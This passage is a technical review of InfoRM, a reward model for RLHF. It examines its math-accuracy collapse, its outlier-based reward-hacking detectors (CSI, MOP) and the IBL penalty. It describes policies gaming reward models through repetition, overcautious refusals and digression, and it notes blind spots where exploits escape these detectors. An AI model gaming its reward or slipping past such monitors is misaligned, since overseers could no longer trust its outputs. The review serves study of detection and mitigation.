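InfoRM's worst result is in mathematics, where checking the final answer gives a true score without a judge. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as both policy and reward model. Before PPO, the policy solved an average of 66.9% of problems across two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Training with a standard reward model raised this to 67.8%, while training with InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%. With InfoRM, accuracy on MATH, the harder benchmark, fell from 53.3% to 24.9%, and average accuracy on five further sets of problems fell from 80.0% to 49.9%. Each figure averages three runs with a spread of one or two points, so chance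 is not a plausible explanation for the drops. The true score diverged sharply from InfoRM's predicted reward as training went on, which is overoptimization.

InfoRM was nearly as accurate as the standard reward model, so its accuracy would not have predicted this collapse. It ranked 66.1% of the GSM8K and MATH pairs correctly, against 67.9% for the standard model. Yang and colleagues found that the baseline reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, which they suggest contributed to the hacking. The compression penalty alone is probably not the cause, because their own method, CausalRM, applies the same kind of penalty to the code that determines the reward and reached 74.0%. CausalRM adds a second code for features irrelevant to the reward, and requires the two codes together to reconstruct the language model's internal features. A poorly chosen β could also explain the collapse,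 since the best value differed a thousandfold between the two versions of the InfoRM paper.

In dialogue, the same group's results favour InfoRM over the standard model, though only indirectly. On Anthropic's test prompts, CausalRM beat the standard model by 54.8% to 12.1%, but beat InfoRM by only 45.5% to 16.9%. When the group planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly in preferred answers, InfoRM lost 4.0 points of accuracy on Anthropic's pairs, while the standard model lost 11.4.

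### Rising curves and the scaling laws

Miao and colleagues write that InfoRM "consistently prevents reward overoptimization" in the simulation. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not fit a or b, so "prevents" can only mean that the gold score did not drop over the range they tested.

Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) is very sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 7 nats. Halving b moves it to about 400. A run that stopped at 50 nats would show a clear rise and fall with the larger b and steady improvement with the smaller one, even though both policies would eventually overoptimize. InfoRM's rising curves could therefore reflect either a moderate reduction in b or its elimination. Either would be useful, but only elimination would justify training indefinitely. The late declines on harmlessness data and the collapse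 in mathematics make a moderate reduction more plausible.

Aouad and colleagues derived their √log M law for M comparisons by assuming that a comparison between two answers gives no information about any others. InfoRM is supposed to judge unseen answers better, so the theorem does not limit it. The theorem does not strictly limit standard reward models either, yet they followed the √log M curve.

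InfoRM might follow the same curve at a higher level. The bottleneck adds no information about what people prefer. It only changes which rule the reward model learns, out of the many that fit the labels. Even so, a small improvement would have the same effect as a lot more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, a method that increased the gain by 5% at 20,000 comparisons would match a standard model trained on about 55,000. Training InfoRM on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues did with their proxies, would show whether it shifts the curve or changes its slope.

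InfoRM's advantage in generalization is less certain than its inventors' accuracy figures suggest. Yang and colleagues tested dialogue reward models on four datasets outside the training distribution, and InfoRM averaged 59.8% accuracy against 59.7% for the standard model. InfoRM again did better on TruthfulQA, by 3.4 points, but did 3.8 points worse on SHP, a set of preferences taken from Reddit.

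## Reward-hacked answers as outliers: the detection claim, 2024 to 2026

Accuracy on preference pairs did not predict InfoRM's collapse in mathematics, so developers would benefit from a warning during RLHF. Miao and colleagues claim that InfoRM provides one, because hacked answers lie far from the SFT model's answers in InfoRM's latent space.

### GPT-4's labels and the 2024 plots

To test this, Miao and colleagues first had to decide which answers were hacked. They showed GPT-4 a prompt and an answer, and had it label the answer as hacked if it did any of the following:

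- repeated itself severely;
- refused a harmless request out of excessive caution;
- strayed far from the question.

One example from the 2025 paper by Miao and colleagues is an answer about soil for cacti. It wishes the reader luck with their gardening, then starts on instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

The team encoded answers from the SFT model and the trained policies with InfoRM, then plotted the codes using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping close neighbours together. When policies were trained against a standard reward model, most of their hacked answers lay apart from the SFT model's answers. This held on all 16 datasets and for every code length and β the team tested. Policies trained against InfoRM produced far fewer outliers. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances, the plots show that the groups separate but not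 how far apart they are.

In the standard reward model's latent space, answers were more scattered and outliers did not reliably mark hacking. Miao and colleagues attribute this difference to the bottleneck, which they say makes InfoRM's latent space more compact. But the two models differ in width as well as compression. InfoRM's code has 128 numbers, while the final hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096. Testing a 128-number layer trained without the compression penalty would separate the effect of width from that of compression. The outliers also appeared at a β of 0.001, a hundredth of the preferred value, which suggests that strong compression isn't essential.

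### The Cluster Separation Index

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) condenses such a plot into one number that developers can track during training. It replaced the Integrated Cluster Deviation Score that Miao and colleagues had proposed in their February 2024 preprint. The calculation has three steps:

1. Group the policy's answers into clusters in InfoRM's latent space, using DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions.
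2. Find the centre of each cluster and its Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the nearest SFT answer.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 10 form another at distance 6. The CSI is 45 + 60 = 105, and the small cluster contributes more than half of it. If all 100 answers were in the near cluster, the CSI would be 50. Because the CSI is a sum, evaluating twice as many answers from the same distribution also doubles it.

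On Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the CSI of the policy trained against the standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM it remained much lower. Outliers appeared in the plots at the same time as the jump, which is what CSI is designed to measure. The jump would be stronger evidence of reward hacking if answer quality also fell at that point.

In their 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule based on CSI. At each evaluation, the rule divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If CSI has typically moved by 2 per evaluation, a move of more than 20 ends the run. The rule can detect a sudden jump but not a steady climb, because the ratio stays at 1 if CSI rises by 5 every time. It also ignores the direction of the change, so a sharp fall would stop training too. Miao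 and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring lags behind training and requires running the models on test prompts.

CSI can also miss scattered outliers. DBSCAN labels isolated points as noise, and the published pseudocode appears to treat all of them as one cluster. If five outliers lie 6 units to one side of an SFT answer and five lie 6 units to the other, their centre falls on that answer and they add nothing to CSI. The pseudocode also describes its inputs only as coordinates in the latent space, so it is unclear whether CSI uses the full code or the two t-SNE coordinates.

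In a later test with Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm prompts, published in 2025, Miao and colleagues found that Euclidean distance in the full latent space separates hacked answers from normal ones poorly, with heavy overlap between the two groups. CSI measures distances from cluster centres to the nearest SFT answer, so the finding does not strictly refute it, but the team replaced it.

### Mahalanobis distance and MOP

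The 2025 paper measures how far an answer's code s lies from the centre μ of the SFT model's codes, taking account of their covariance matrix Σ:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much SFT answers vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An answer at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the centre then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies in the first direction and 10 if it lies in the second.

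In the AlpacaFarm test, hacked answers formed a separate group by Mahalanobis distance. If the latent codes of the SFT answers had followed InfoRM's standard normal prior exactly, their covariance matrix Σ would have been the identity matrix, and Mahalanobis distance would have agreed with Euclidean distance. The two distances disagreed, which implies that hacked answers deviate mainly in directions where SFT answers vary little.

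The team found larger Mahalanobis distances for hacked answers across four language models and 15 datasets. Normal answers from the same policies stayed close to the SFT answers. This is the best evidence for the claim because it shows that training did not move all of a policy's answers away from the SFT model's.

To turn distances into a test, the paper assumes that the SFT codes follow a multivariate normal distribution, so the squared distance of an SFT answer follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. With 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer lies about 11.3 from the centre, and only 1% lie beyond about 13. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers beyond that cut-off.

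The narrow gap between 11.3 and 13 makes MOP sensitive to small changes spread over many dimensions. If a policy's codes were about 15% more spread out than the SFT model's in every direction, roughly half its answers would count as outliers. But an otherwise ordinary answer shifted three standard deviations in one direction has only about a 4% chance of crossing the cut-off, and the shift would have to exceed six standard deviations for that chance to reach 50%.

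Better answers won't necessarily be flagged as outliers. If the reward were a linear function of the code, an answer could score three standard deviations above the SFT average and still usually pass the outlier test. But an exploit that shifted the code only in the direction that raises the reward would usually pass too.

In practice, MOP involves two further adjustments that the paper mentions only in footnotes. The first is a "locality-preserving mapping" of the codes, which makes hacked answers stand out more. The paper does not specify the mapping, but if it reduced the number of dimensions, the cut-off would change, to about 3 with two dimensions. The second is a filter that keeps only codes within a high-probability region so that their distribution is approximately normal. If it removed the most unusual 5% of SFT answers from the reference set, a policy identical to the SFT model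 could start with an MOP of about 5% instead of 1%.

For policies trained against standard reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. For InfoRM, it also rose late in training when β was below 0.1, but stayed low when β was 0.1 or higher. Win rates judged by GPT-4 independently supported a β of 0.1, so MOP can be useful for choosing settings even if it misclassifies individual answers.

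Early stopping based on MOP improved the standard model's results on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful more than adding a KL penalty did. The KL penalty is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since KL penalties did poorly on helpfulness prompts throughout the 2025 experiments. Stopping at a fixed KL divergence, which needs no detector, would be a harder comparison.

### Penalizing distance during training

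IBL, short for Information Bottleneck Latent regularization, uses the same distance as a penalty. During RLHF, the policy maximizes

average of [reward − γ·D]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0.1, the value the team recommends, an answer at the typical distance of 11.3 loses 1.13 points of reward. Moving it three standard deviations in one direction raises the distance to 11.7 and costs only another 0.04. An answer at distance 30 loses 3 points. IBL therefore barely affects modest shifts, while a KL penalty charges for every change in the probabilities of words, including harmless changes in phrasing. IBL also reuses the code that InfoRM computes for the reward, so it adds little work.

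The table shows the percentages of GPT-4 comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost in the 2025 experiments. The rest were ties.

| Base model | Helpful, against InfoRM alone | Harmless, against InfoRM alone | Helpful, against InfoRM with KL | Harmless, against InfoRM with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
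| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

IBL helped most on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone had left some reward hacking. InfoRM alone had also lost to the standard reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness, and adding IBL turned those losses into wins. With Llama3-8B, for example, InfoRM lost narrowly on Anthropic-Harmless without IBL but won by 42.1% to 18.8% with it. In the low hacking-risk setting, IBL helped less on Anthropic-Harmless, where InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone by 28.5% to 19.8%.

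A KL penalty protected InfoRM nearly as well as IBL did on harmlessness, but it made the answers much less helpful. IBL's large lead on helpfulness may be partly due to a KL weight that was too high for those prompts. Even so, the win rates are better evidence for IBL than its low MOP, because a policy penalized for Mahalanobis distance will learn to reduce it whether or not its answers improve.

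### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues also argue that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which judges each action by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Their proof assumes that the reward is a linear function w·h of an answer's code h. Preference data leave some uncertainty about the weights w, represented by an ellipsoid of plausible values around the estimate. The lowest reward within it is

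estimated reward − c·√(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where c grows with the size of the ellipsoid. The penalty is largest in directions where SFT answers vary little, because comparisons between such answers reveal little about the weights there. This gives a good reason to distrust high rewards in exactly the directions where the hacked answers deviated.

To use the SFT covariance Σ, the proof assumes that the two answers in each preference pair are independent draws from the SFT model and that their codes average zero. In the experiments, the preference data came from Anthropic, while the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The two answers in a pair also share a prompt, so their codes are unlikely to be independent. InfoRM's decoder is a small neural network rather than a linear function. The zero-mean assumption matters less, because subtracting one code from the other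 cancels any common average.

The claimed equivalence between IBL and the pessimistic objective fails even if all the assumptions hold. The proof starts with one worst-case set of weights for the whole policy, then changes the objective by moving the minimum inside the average, so that every answer gets its own worst case. For a policy identical to the SFT model, the average code is zero, so the original objective imposes no penalty, but IBL imposes one based on an average distance of about 11.3. IBL is therefore a more cautious version of the pessimistic objective.

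The theory also implies that γ should shrink as preference data accumulate. If the other constants stay fixed, four times as many comparisons would halve the penalty. Miao and colleagues instead choose γ by trying several values.

### Missing error rates and undetectable exploits

The papers support the detector with plots but do not report what share of hacked answers it catches or what share of good answers it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hacked, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 hacked answers and about 48 good ones, so just over half of its alarms would be false. MOP's 1% level does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate, because it applies to answers from the SFT model, and a good policy is supposed to move away from that model.

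The labels are also limited because GPT-4's three criteria cover obvious failures and leave out flattery, confident falsehoods and wrong solutions that stay on topic. Miao and colleagues reply that the criteria follow hacking behaviours documented in earlier work, and that GPT-4's labels align closely with human standards. That supports the labels for these behaviours, but not the broader claim that reward hacking in general produces outliers. Repetition and digression also tend to make answers longer, so answer length would be a natural baseline to compare the detector against.

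A detector that uses InfoRM's code will miss exploits that depend on information the bottleneck has discarded. The reward and the Mahalanobis distance both depend on an answer only through its code, so a false answer and a true one with the same code get the same reward and the same distance. No other test on the code can tell them apart either. The more information the bottleneck discards, the more such pairs there can be.

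To compare InfoRM with rival methods, the team checked policies trained with ensembles and WARM for hacking. Because of budget constraints, they did this only by looking for outliers in InfoRM's latent space, which they justify by pointing to the consistent pattern across models and datasets. But other reward models may have flaws that InfoRM's latent space does not reveal, in which case the plots would understate hacking. The plots could also overstate it if those policies had found good answers unlike the SFT model's.

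Mathematics would allow a more demanding test, because solutions can be checked against correct final answers instead of labeled by GPT-4. In the runs where Yang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse, a useful detector should have flagged the problem before most of the accuracy was lost. Wrong solutions should also have been farther from the SFT model's answers than correct solutions to the same problems were.

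Miao and colleagues proposed another warning signal in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, presented at ICML 2025. They define energy loss as the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for the state leaving it. Energy loss grows during RLHF, and they associate an excessive increase with reward hacking. To counter this, they penalize changes in energy loss relative to the SFT model. Since the signal comes from the policy, it works with any reward model and does not depend on what InfoRM's code retains. The team again used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers, so the two signals could agree and still miss the same hacked answers.
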